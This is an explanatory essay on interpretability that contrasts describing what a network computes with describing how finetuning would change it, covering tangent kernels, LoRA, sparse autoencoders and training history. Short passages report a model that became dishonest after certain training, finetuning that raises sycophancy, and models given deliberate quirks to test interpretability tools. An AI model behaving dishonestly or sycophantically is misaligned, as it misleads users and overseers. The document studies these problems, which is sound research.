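# Should interpretability describe what a network computes or how training would change it?

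## Parameters, activations and gradients

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside neural networks, the trained programs behind chatbots and most other current AI. Most work in the field explains a network after training, describing what its internal quantities represent and how they combine into an answer. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) contrast this reverse engineering with work in deep learning theory on how a network changes during training.

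The difference matters to anyone who has to train a model further. A developer might want to improve a well-behaved language model at some line of work by finetuning it, which means continuing its training on a small extra dataset. The developer would like to know beforehand how this will change the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a case where the developer found out only after training. The training of its predecessor, Opus 4.7, had included business skills and robustness against adversarial agents, and Anthropic later discovered that this had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. The company left this training out for Opus 4.8, which then fell for scammers more often and negotiated worse deals in a simulated retail business.

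Reading a finetuning dataset is often not enough to predict how it will change a model. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) showed machine learning researchers 64 finetuning datasets and asked them to predict a behaviour that each would produce. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, where guessing gives 50%, while a leading language model reached 86% on the same datasets. Language models did much worse on a benchmark that Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Alignment Forecasting*. For each question, the forecaster has to say whether finetuning a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a given failing, such as sycophancy. With a direct prompt and no other help, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8% and Claude Fable 5 scored 51.0%, where guessing again gives 50%.

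A related problem arises during training. The aim of a model's behaviour may change, and its behaviour on the training data may not reveal the change. In both cases the network's internals provide further evidence, and using it requires a few concepts.

### What training changes

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. A language model cuts its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies each list by a matrix, which is a table of constants, and applies a simple fixed rule to the result, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The last layer produces one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

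The constants in the matrices are the network's parameters, or weights. Training adjusts them, but they stay fixed while people use the model. An activation is the value that a unit or a layer takes while the network processes one input. Asking a chatbot a new question therefore changes its activations but not its parameters.

The activations of one layer are a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions, called activation space. Similarly, the parameters of the whole network are a point in parameter space, which has billions of dimensions for a large model. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of very small networks, treats features of the input as directions in activation space. In this sense, an activation feature is a direction that represents one property of the input, such as being in French.

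Training needs a measure of error, the loss. It is a single number that is large when the network's outputs are far from the desired ones. For a language model it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. A gradient step moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

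θ′ = θ − η·∇L

Here θ is all the parameters together, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step many times on many examples. Large models mostly use refinements such as the Adam optimiser, which rescales the step separately for each parameter, but the standard formulas apply to the plain step.

Finetuning is the same procedure with a different starting point: the weights of an already trained model. Full finetuning adjusts all of them. A cheaper method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), comes from Hu and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, and leaves the original weights alone. It replaces a weight matrix W with

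W′ = W + γ·B·A

where γ is a fixed constant and B and A are two thin matrices, the only part that trains. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns, A has 16 rows, and together they contain about 131,000. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. B starts out as all zeros, so the model's behaviour is unchanged until the first step.

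Experiments on finetuning often use LoRA, so it matters whether LoRA is a fair substitute for full finetuning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compared the two on Llama and Qwen models. LoRA did as well as full finetuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, but fell behind when the dataset was too large for the capacity of the added matrices.

### A gradient step by hand

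A network with two parameters is enough to show all of these quantities. Let

f(x) = w₁·w₂·x

with w₁ = w₂ = 1 and the input x = 1. The first layer multiplies the input by w₁, which gives the hidden activation w₁·x = 1. The second layer multiplies that by w₂, so the output is also 1. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, use a slightly more general version of this network, with a list of numbers as its input, because it is simple enough to solve exactly and still shows much of what happens in larger networks.

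Two derivatives describe how the output depends on the parameters. If w₁ rises by a tiny amount, the output rises by w₂·x times that amount, and if w₂ rises, the output rises by w₁·x times as much. Both derivatives equal 1 here. The sum of their squares is

w₂² + w₁² = 1 + 1 = 2

and this number is the network's tangent kernel for the input x = 1 paired with itself.

Suppose the desired output is y = 2 and the loss is the squared error ½(f − y)². The loss starts at ½(1 − 2)² = 0.5, and its derivative with respect to the output is f − y = −1. By the chain rule, the loss's derivative with respect to each weight is −1 × 1 = −1. With a learning rate of 0.001, the gradient step raises each weight from 1 to 1.001.

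| Quantity | Formula | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | w₁ and w₂ | 1 and 1 | 1.001 and 1.001 |
| Hidden activation | w₁·x | 1 | 1.001 |
| Output | w₁·w₂·x | 1 | 1.002001 |
| Loss | ½(f − 2)² | 0.5 | about 0.498 |
| Tangent kernel | w₁² + w₂² | 2 | 2.004002 |

The output has moved by about 0.002. The kernel gives this figure without any need to carry out the step, since the change in the output is approximately

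η · (kernel) · (y − f) = 0.001 · 2 · 1 = 0.002

The remaining 0.000001 arises because the output depends on the product of the two weights, and both of them moved.

The same step also changes the output on inputs that were not part of the training. For x = 3, both derivatives are 3. Multiplying each by the matching derivative for x = 1 and adding the products gives 3·1 + 3·1 = 6, the kernel entry for this pair of inputs. The predicted change on x = 3 is then 0.001·6·1 = 0.006, and the true output goes from 3 to 3.006003. For x = −1, the kernel entry is −2, and the output falls by about 0.002. The developer wants to know this effect of one example on another, with a training example in place of x = 1 and some future conversation in place of x = 3.

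### Jacobian, tangent kernel and Hessian

The Jacobian, J, is the matrix of derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its parameters. It has one row for each output on each input and one column for each parameter. For the two-parameter network on the inputs 1 and 3, its rows are (1, 1) and (3, 3).

The tangent kernel is the product of the Jacobian with its own transpose, the same table with rows and columns exchanged:

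K = J·Jᵀ

Each entry of K is the sum, over all parameters, of the products of two inputs' derivatives. In the example, K has the rows (2, 6) and (6, 18). A small step on one input that raises its output also raises the other input's output if their entry is large and positive, and leaves it unchanged if the entry is zero. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), describes the kernel as a measure of how similar two examples are in the model's gradient space. This can differ from how similar they look to a reader.

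Jacot and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and proved that the kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide networks. In a finite network, it changes as the weights change, as it did from 2 to about 2.004 in the table above. A kernel computed from a finite network's actual weights at one moment is called the "empirical" neural tangent kernel, usually abbreviated eNTK.

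A language model has thousands of output scores, so each pair of inputs has a block of kernel entries with one row and one column per vocabulary token. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, sets out the one-step formula for this case, building on work by Ren and Sutherland. If the model trains on the prompt x with the answer y, the log-probabilities that it gives on another prompt x′ change by approximately

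−η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

The factor G is the derivative of the loss with respect to the scores on the training example. It represents the error, as f − y = −1 does in the small network. K transfers the effect from one prompt to the other, and A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. The formula ignores terms of order η² and applies directly only to the first token of an answer. Longer answers are more complicated because each later token depends on the ones before it.

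The kernel is a sum over the parameters being trained, so LoRA and full finetuning have different kernels for the same model. At the start of LoRA training, only B contributes to the sum. The derivatives with respect to A are all zero because A's output is multiplied by B, which is initialized to zero.

The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters:

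H = ∇²L

The Hessian has one row and one column for each parameter, and it measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction of parameter space. In the small network, the weights w₁ = w₂ = √2 give exactly the desired output of 2, and the Hessian there has the rows (2, 2) and (2, 2). The loss climbs steeply if both weights increase together, but it barely changes if one increases and the other decreases by the same small amount, because their product stays almost the same. The curvature in that second direction is zero. Large networks have many such flat directions, which cause difficulties for any method that has to divide by the curvature.

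Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, points out that the kernel and the Hessian are closely related. The kernel multiplies two Jacobians and sums over parameters, which gives a table indexed by inputs. The Hessian is roughly the product in the other order, Jᵀ·J, which sums over the data and gives a table indexed by parameters. With a squared-error loss, the approximation is exact once the network fits its data. At w₁ = w₂ = √2, both rows of Jᵀ·J are (2, 2), and so are both rows of the Hessian H. At the starting weights, where the error is still 1, Jᵀ·J has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), while the true Hessian has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1).

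The practical obstacle to using the Jacobian and the Hessian is their size. Lin calculates that the Jacobian of a model with 100 million parameters, on 1,000 inputs with 100 possible outputs each, would take up 40,000 gigabytes of memory. The Hessian of the same model would have 10¹⁶ entries. Researchers therefore rarely construct these matrices in full, and instead use approximations or procedures that only multiply the matrix by a vector.

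### Two kinds of description

Describing a network's computation means explaining how the network, with its current weights, turns inputs into outputs. The small network multiplies the input by w₁, then multiplies the result by w₂. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders give this kind of description for larger networks. Sparse autoencoders express a layer's activations through a few active features at a time, and transcoders do the same for its input-output map. Parameter decomposition also describes the computation, by splitting the weights into components so that only a few are needed for any one input.

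A description of the response describes how the network would change if it trained on given data. In the small network, for example, a small training step on x = 1 moves the output there by 2·η·(y − f). Tangent-kernel analysis gives descriptions of this kind. So do influence functions, which estimate the effect of giving one training example slightly more or less weight, and susceptibilities, which measure how a chosen part of the network responds to a small shift in the data.

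Descriptions of how training would change a network are usually first-order, meaning that they treat the effect of training as proportional to a small step from the current weights. The note *Neural Tangent Kernel for Explaining NNs* proposes recomputing the sensitivity of one prediction to one training example at successive snapshots of the weights, because this sensitivity generally changes during training.

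The phrase "parameter space" can hide this distinction, because parameter decomposition and the tangent kernel both start from the weights. Parameter decomposition looks for the parts of the weights that the network uses on a given input, while the kernel depends on how outputs would change if the weights changed. People can also use the same mathematical object for different purposes. Lin, for example, takes the kernel's leading eigenvectors, the main patterns in that table of inputs, as candidates for the features that a trained network already uses.

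## Why one description does not settle the other

The case for describing how training would change a network, as well as what the network computes now, rests on a short argument:

1. Questions about further training, such as whether a finetuning dataset will make a model more sycophantic, ask how the network will change.
2. A summary of what the network computes now does not determine how it will change.
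3. Answering these questions therefore requires some description of the network's response to training.

The first premise is close to a definition, but it limits the argument's scope. The argument does not apply to the aim that *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets for the field, which is to explain how a network computes useful answers. It also does not apply to whether a model has already changed, since researchers can compare descriptions of the computation from two points in training. The more contentious claim is that a summary of the computation does not determine how the network would respond to training, and very small networks are enough to prove it.

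### Same function, different response

The network f(x) = w₁·w₂·x returns its input unchanged when both weights are 1. It computes the same function when w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. At x = 1, its tangent kernel, w₁² + w₂², is 2 in the first case and 100.01 in the second. With a desired output of 2 and a learning rate of 0.001, one gradient step raises the output from 1 to about 1.002 in the first case and to about 1.1 in the second. Comparing the two networks' outputs before training could not have revealed this roughly 50-fold difference in how far the output moves.

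In this example, a smaller learning rate for the second network would make the first steps match. That remedy fails once the input has more than one number. Kunin and colleagues study the network f(x) = a·(w·x), where x and w are lists of numbers, w·x is the sum of their products, and a is a single number. Its kernel entry for two inputs is

K(x, x′) = a²·(x·x′) + (w·x)·(w·x′)

Suppose two networks each take two numbers as input. One has a = 10 and w = (0.1, 0), and the other has a = 0.1 and w = (10, 0). Both output the first number and ignore the second. For the input (1, 0), both have a kernel of 100.01, so they adjust their use of the first number equally fast. For the input (0, 1), the kernel is 100 in the network with a = 10 and 0.01 in the other. If new training data require the second number, the network with a = 10 begins learning to use it 10,000 times as fast. Changing the learning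 rates to remove this difference would create one for the first number.

The scale of the weights can also determine which parts of a network learn. Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, trained small networks to imitate a single target unit. (A ReLU unit replaces negative values with zero.) In one demonstration, eight units start with the same direction, and each contributes one eighth of the output. If all eight have the same balance between incoming and outgoing weights, they all turn towards the target and keep equal shares. If one unit has a relatively large outgoing weight and the other seven have relatively large incoming weights, that unit learns the target so quickly that little error remains to train the others, and their contributions shrink to zero. The two networks make identical predictions before training and converge to the same predictions.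 Wang proved the result for normally distributed inputs, a starting direction within 60 degrees of the target, and a sufficiently large imbalance.

Something similar can happen in language models if we use a benchmark score to summarize what they compute. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, compared snapshots of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The snapshot trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, but after finetuning to follow instructions it did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. In controlled experiments on much smaller models, adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights did more damage to models that had trained for longer. The OLMo-1B comparison is weaker evidence than the small networks discussed earlier, because the two snapshots do not compute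 the same function. The effect also did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

### Same activations, different response

On the input 1, the hidden activation is 1 in one version of w₁·w₂·x and 10 in the other, so a summary that included activations would distinguish them. But networks with identical activations can still respond differently to training.

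The networks f(x) = w·x and g(x) = (u + v)·x compute the same function when u + v = w. At x = 1, however, the kernel of f is 1 and the kernel of g is 2, because u and v each take a full gradient step and both steps add to the output. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2022) proved a more general result in *Re-parameterizing Your Optimizers rather than Architectures*. Two parallel linear branches with fixed scale factors α and β train exactly like a single branch whose gradient is α² + β² times as large. They concluded that "inference-time equivalency does not imply training-time equivalency".

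Halving the learning rate would cancel the difference between f and g. With LoRA, the difference can be in what the network is able to learn. Because B starts at zero, LoRA's added term γ·B·A leaves every activation of the original network unchanged at first, but training can then alter only A and B. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix, the first step of ordinary finetuning would change that matrix by −η·G. The first step with the adapter changes it by

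−η·γ²·G·Aᵀ·A

The factor Aᵀ·A discards any part of the gradient that lies outside the directions of A's rows. In an extreme case, A has the single row (1, 0) and the layer's input is (0, 1). A then maps the input to zero, so the adapter learns nothing from that example, however long it trains on it. In practice the rows of A are random and only part of the gradient is lost, but *Activation Boundary Matching* (2025) warns that the first update may still filter out components that the task needs.

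How much this matters depends on the adapter's rank. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) proves that a random adapter of high enough rank almost preserves the kernel. LoRA then trains much like full finetuning, if training uses plain gradient steps and the kernel describes it well.

Even two adapters of the same size can respond differently to training. The product B·A is zero if either matrix is zero, so a developer can start with a random A and a zero B, or the reverse. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024), in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics*, tried both on the language model RoBERTa-large, which behaved identically at the start in both cases. On MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the best accuracy was 90.69% with a random A and 89.47% with a random B. The best learning rate was eight times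 as high with a random A. On QNLI, an easier task, the best learning rates were the same, but a random A still gave better accuracy.

### Same kernel, different function

Two models can also have the same kernel but compute different functions. In the linear model f(x) = w·x, the derivative of the output with respect to w is x, so the kernel entry for two inputs is x·x′ whatever w is. Models with w = 2 and w = −5 therefore have the same kernel, even though their outputs have opposite signs on every nonzero input. In the infinitely wide networks of *Neural Tangent Kernel*, training also changes the function but not the kernel.

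The kernel alone is not enough to predict a training step, because the predicted change, η·K·(y − f), also depends on the current output f. If the desired output at x = 1 is 2, the model with w = 2 has no error and training leaves it unchanged, while the model with w = −5 has an error of 7 and training changes it. A description of how a network would respond to training on particular data must therefore include the network's current outputs on that data, but it need not explain how the network computes them.

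### What a summary should keep

The main reply to the argument is that the architecture and parameters determine what the network computes now and, together with the training data, the optimiser and any random choices made during training, also determine the result of training. A researcher with all of this could compute the kernel or finetune a copy. This reply is correct, but nobody can read billions of parameters, so the dispute is over which facts a readable summary should keep.

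A summary of the response has to specify the optimiser. Malladi and colleagues derived a separate kernel for the early steps of training with Adam, which behave roughly as if each parameter moved by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss. Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015), in *Path-SGD*, designed an optimiser that adjusts each weight's step to the size of the other weights on its paths through the network. Under these three rules, the two versions of w₁·w₂·x respond as follows to one step with a learning rate of 0.001:

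| Training rule | Change in output from (1, 1) | Change in output from (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient step | 0.002001 | 0.100011 |
| Fixed-size step, as in early Adam | 0.002001 | 0.010101 |
| Path-SGD | 0.002001 | 0.002001 |

The 50-fold difference shrinks to about 5-fold with fixed-size steps and disappears with Path-SGD. Neyshabur and colleagues also tested rescaling in image classifiers with two hidden layers of 4,000 units. Rescaling the weights of randomly chosen units without changing the function badly damaged training with two standard optimisers, but Path-SGD produced identical learning curves with and without the rescaling.

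Another reply is that the examples are possible but may not resemble networks in actual use. Kunin and colleagues show that training in very small steps keeps the difference w₁² − w₂² constant. If the two weights start out equal in size, they stay that way, and the kernel is always twice the absolute value of w₁·w₂. For networks with that history, the function does determine the kernel. Under such training, the weights (10, 0.1) can arise only if the difference was already 99.99 at the start. Ordinary training might similarly make a large model's present computation a good guide to how further training would change it, and in practice summaries of both kinds do predict some effects of finetuning. The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than it first appears to, namely that a summary of the computation may well help to predict training, but only experiments can establish how reliable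 it is.

A detailed account of a network's internals may also be a better guide than its outputs to how training would change it. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull, one produced by an open-ended evolutionary search and the other by conventional gradient descent. The evolved network had orderly hidden units, and changing its weights tended to change meaningful aspects of the picture. In the conventionally trained network, the same information was scattered and entangled. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that such disorder makes later learning harder in large models too, but their experiments on small drawing networks cannot establish this.

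The AI company Goodfire wants to combine the two kinds of description. Its essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes splitting the gradient from a training text into sparse autoencoder features, whose readable labels would indicate what the text would teach the network. The labels come from describing what the network computes now, but the method still needs the gradient to determine which of the labelled features training would change.

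### Saphra's argument from training history

In the two-weight network, knowing how training began supplied a fact that the function alone left out. Naomi Saphra, who studies the training of language models, makes a separate argument for examining a network's past. In her 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, she uses the title as a label for methods that examine only a model's final state and ignore how it developed. She argues that without this history it is hard to tell a useful analysis from a pleasing story. Some structures in a finished network may be left over from an earlier stage, like the human tailbone, and others may be side effects of training that never had a use.

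Saphra's main example is the selective neuron, a unit in an image classifier that responds strongly to one class, such as cats. Classifiers perform better if researchers prevent these units from forming during training, as she explained in a 2025 interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, so the presence of such units does not show that the classifier needs them. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), including Saphra, attribute the units to an early phase of training. They complain that most researchers who study the mechanisms inside networks ask which computations a model performs and neglect why those computations developed.

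Saphra argues that switching off a unit in a finished network and observing what breaks does not reveal the unit's function, because it may interact with many others. She adds that such interventions put the network in unfamiliar conditions, where it may behave erratically for unrelated reasons. Training offers a further check, because a structure responsible for an ability should appear at about the same time as the ability. In one language model, a structure that tracks syntax formed just before the model improved sharply at difficult grammar. Biderman and colleagues report that researchers studying this model then altered when the structure formed and confirmed that it caused the improvement.

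Recent evidence also suggests that training history affects what interpretability tools find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares 61 models that researchers deliberately gave a known quirk to test such tools. The models were made with seven training methods and matched for how strongly they show the quirk. How easily the tools could interpret a model depended strongly on the training method, and a more realistic way of instilling the quirk often made the models harder to interpret. A tool's success on one such model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another with the same behaviour.

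Saphra limits the claim. In The Gradient, she accepts that causal claims require interventions and that some simple claims, such as that a neuron activates in the presence of some property, need no training history. She proposes only that researchers repeat an analysis on several snapshots from training. Open model families such as Pythia make this possible, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, credits them with enabling systematic study of how behaviours form. But companies rarely release intermediate snapshots of their own models, and outsiders even more rarely see more than one training run of a large model.

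Biderman and colleagues respond to the objection that training is too random for a theory by arguing that partial theories already make useful predictions. Scaling laws, for example, forecast a model's loss from its size and training budget. They also respond to the objection that safety work cannot wait for such a theory. They concede that quick fixes after training are often necessary, but blame many recurring failures on relying on these fixes.

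A more basic objection is that two networks with identical weights give identical answers, however they were trained. They also respond identically to the same finetuning if the optimiser's state is reset. Training history is therefore evidence about a network, which can help researchers choose between explanations that fit the final weights equally well, as far as anyone can test. But even a complete record of how a model reached its current weights does not show how training on the next dataset will change it, so that response still needs its own description.

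## Features found in activations

Researchers usually describe what a network computes by listing the features in its activations. Individual units don't work well as features because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. The common explanation is superposition. A network can represent more features than a layer has dimensions if the features' directions overlap and only a few features are present in any one input. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to recover these directions.

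### How sparse autoencoders and transcoders work

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one, whose weights stay fixed. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers, z:

z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

Its decoder then rebuilds x from that list:

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and the columns together form the dictionary. Apart from the constant b_dec, the reconstruction x̂ is a sum of these directions, weighted by the entries of z. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective, which is to minimise the average of

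‖x − x̂‖² + λ·‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the absolute values in z. It pushes most entries of z to zero. Without the penalty, the SAE could learn to copy its input, since z has more than enough entries to hold x. For example, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 directions for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, where each activation has 2,304 numbers.

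The penalty also shrinks the entries that stay active. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes newer designs that avoid this. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero, and a JumpReLU SAE sets entries below a learned threshold to zero. After training, researchers label each feature, usually by asking a language model what the texts that activate the feature have in common.

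A transcoder has the same two parts, but it predicts a layer's output F(x) from the layer's input x, so its error term is ‖F(x) − x̂‖². According to the annotations to *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a song about interpretability methods, an SAE approximates a representation, while a transcoder approximates a computation.

An SAE with a low loss supports the claim that a layer's activations are sums of a few directions from a fixed dictionary. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* spells out the stronger claim that many users of SAEs want, which is that each direction has a specific function in the model and that any mechanism can be usefully broken down into such directions. The loss does not test this stronger claim. An accurate transcoder shows that a few features at a time are enough to reproduce a layer's output, but the layer may compute that output by different steps.

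### Features of the activations and features of the model

Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which give the simplest account of the statistical patterns in a layer's activations, from features of the model, which the model's computations use. Apollo Research argues that any method that decomposes one layer's activations in isolation is likely to find features of the activations, and gives four kinds of example.

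Activations inherit patterns from the data, whether or not the network uses them. Suppose a network receives two numbers that always fall on a complicated curve, but treats them as independent. Its activations will still follow the curve, and an SAE may devote features to it. Commenters on the post replied that researchers can test a feature by changing it and checking whether the outputs change as expected. They also recommended end-to-end training, which fits an SAE so that replacing the original activations with its reconstruction leaves the network's final outputs the same. The SAE then doesn't have to preserve details that don't affect the outputs. Transcoders help less here. If a layer merely rotates the plane, a transcoder can still describe it as turning segments of the curve into rotated segments, as the post acknowledges.

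An SAE may also divide up the activations differently from the network. For example, the activations might lie along a curve in ten dimensions. An SAE with 500 features might assign each feature a short segment of the curve, while the network uses 100 directions, which are coarse along most of the curve and fine where later layers need precision. One commenter saw little harm in this, because it can be useful to study a network at several levels of detail, and researchers could work out the network's own division from the later layers. The authors answered that the same is true of the raw units, which represent the activations without error. In their view, the purpose of a decomposition is to find the network's own features, so decomposing a single layer is not enough if finding them requires information from later layers.

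The third example concerns features that combine. A network represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. Suppose that red, blue, square and circle each have their own direction of length 1, at right angles to the others. Two dictionaries of four features reconstruct these activations perfectly:

| Dictionary | Features active on a red square | Sum of absolute values in z |
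|---|---|---|
| Red, blue, square, circle | 2 | 2 |
| Red square, blue square, red circle, blue circle | 1 | about 1.41 |

The sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary, although the network uses the first. End-to-end training would not change this, because both dictionaries preserve the network's outputs exactly. A commenter objected that the second dictionary misrepresents nothing, since the effects of "red square" and "red circle" on later layers together give the effect of "red". The authors also accept that the SAE sparsity penalty does not always favour combinations. If three properties of one kind and three of another are present at once, there are nine combinations but only six separate properties, so the separate properties are sparser. They argue that in both cases the penalty selects the sparser option, which may not be the one the network uses.

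Finally, a network may need several units to compute one quantity. For example, a layer might approximate x² with a weighted sum of ten ReLU units. Later layers use only that sum, which is one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space, but nothing in the activations distinguishes it from other directions. An SAE would probably return several other directions that each look roughly related to x². The problem is harder to notice in a layer of 40,000 units that computes 80,000 such functions, because the functions share units. Transcoders are a better answer to this problem because they have to match the layer's output, where x² does appear. The authors thought that ordinary transcoders would struggle with this example but probably succeed.

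A commenter said that the post contained no conclusive argument. The authors agreed and pointed out that they had written only "may be doomed" in the title. They consider transcoders and end-to-end training steps in the right direction, but doubt that any published method handles all four examples. They also suggest decomposing the weights directly, which Apollo Research was already attempting.

### What dictionaries miss

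The post's examples are hypothetical, but SAEs can miss features even in data that fit the superposition hypothesis perfectly. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave their SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. In the more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others recovered almost none.

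TopK's success depends on knowing how many features should be active, which nobody knows for a real language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another experiment on artificial data, in which TopK recovered 98.4% of the features when k was 20 and 23.4% when k was 50. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) also reports SAEs that had very low reconstruction error even though only a small minority of the true features had their own direction.

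The true features of real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with versions that kept some of their weights at or near random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's knowledge. The most flexible version required each dictionary direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) Up to 36% of a direction's squared length can therefore still come from training, so the result is better evidence against the standard scores than against SAE features.

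Other well-known defects include splitting, which spreads one concept over several features, and absorption, in which a specialized feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a "French text" feature might not activate on a French recipe because a "French recipe" feature already covers it. An inactive feature is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent, which matters to anyone who hopes to show that a model is not thinking about deception.

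Reconstruction error also varies widely between models. *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, a 2026 paper on removing weights from language models, reports that Google's official SAEs left 1.1% of the variance unexplained on Gemma 3 1B but 26.7% on a Gemma 2 model. Earlier research found structure in the unexplained part, so it is not necessarily noise.

SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points also learn different features, as Paulo and Belrose found (cited in Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026, *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*). The training objective helps explain this, because splitting one feature with an activation of 1 into two identical features with activations of 0.5 changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty. The loss alone therefore cannot determine which dictionary is the network's own.

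### Comparisons with simpler methods

If SAE features are the network's own concepts, they should detect those concepts well. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial data with known features to compare SAEs with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the raw activations with labelled examples. The probes reached an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. The new SAE designs in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) improved only marginally on older ones when tested on 113 real datasets where earlier SAEs had offered little advantage over probes.

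In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), however, classifiers that used SAE features beat probes on raw activations in most tasks. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the choice of probe matters. The positive results on Gemma models came from comparisons with probes that were given only the last token's activations, and in another study the advantage of SAEs shrank when the probes combined information from all the tokens. They do not think this explains the whole disagreement, because the studies also differed in other ways.

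SAEs have a similar record in steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding to its activations. On CLaS-Bench, a test of making a model answer in a chosen language, a direction computed from average raw activations scored 84.5 and the SAE equivalent scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so the use of an SAE may not explain the whole gap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that bad labels caused some of the earlier failures. They chose and labelled features by matching them with the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts. With these labels, steering came close to the LoRA baseline on AxBench, a benchmark where SAEs had previously done badly, but still did worse than asking for the topic in the prompt.

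A probe needs labels for a concept researchers already have in mind, whereas an SAE can suggest concepts they had not thought to look for. These comparisons do not measure that advantage, but they do suggest that an SAE is rarely the best tool for tracking a known concept.

### What a dictionary implies about further training

The SAE objective doesn't include the network's gradients, so two networks with the same activations have the same best SAE, even if they respond differently to training, like the two LoRA initializations that Hayou and colleagues compared. Transcoders have the same limitation, because a single transcoder would fit both of the networks w·x and (u + v)·x, which compute the same function but learn at different speeds.

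A dictionary might still help to predict the effects of finetuning if finetuning mostly reuses existing features. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether SAEs fitted to a base model, which has only learned to predict text, still fit after finetuning turns it into a chatbot. The SAEs still fit for Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model, once unusually large activations (less than 1% of the total) were excluded, but not for Gemma v1 2B, whose weights had changed an unusual amount. The Mistral SAE's fit was imperfect, but training it on another 5 million tokens made it about as good as a new one trained on 800 million.

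Results are also mixed for narrower finetuning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a course project, tested a Mistral model finetuned on mathematics and a Gemma model finetuned on Python code. The average cosine similarity between activations before and after finetuning was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma. The SAE still worked reasonably well on Mistral but did much worse on Gemma. The Gemma model had also been instruction-trained, so the Python data may not have caused the whole change.

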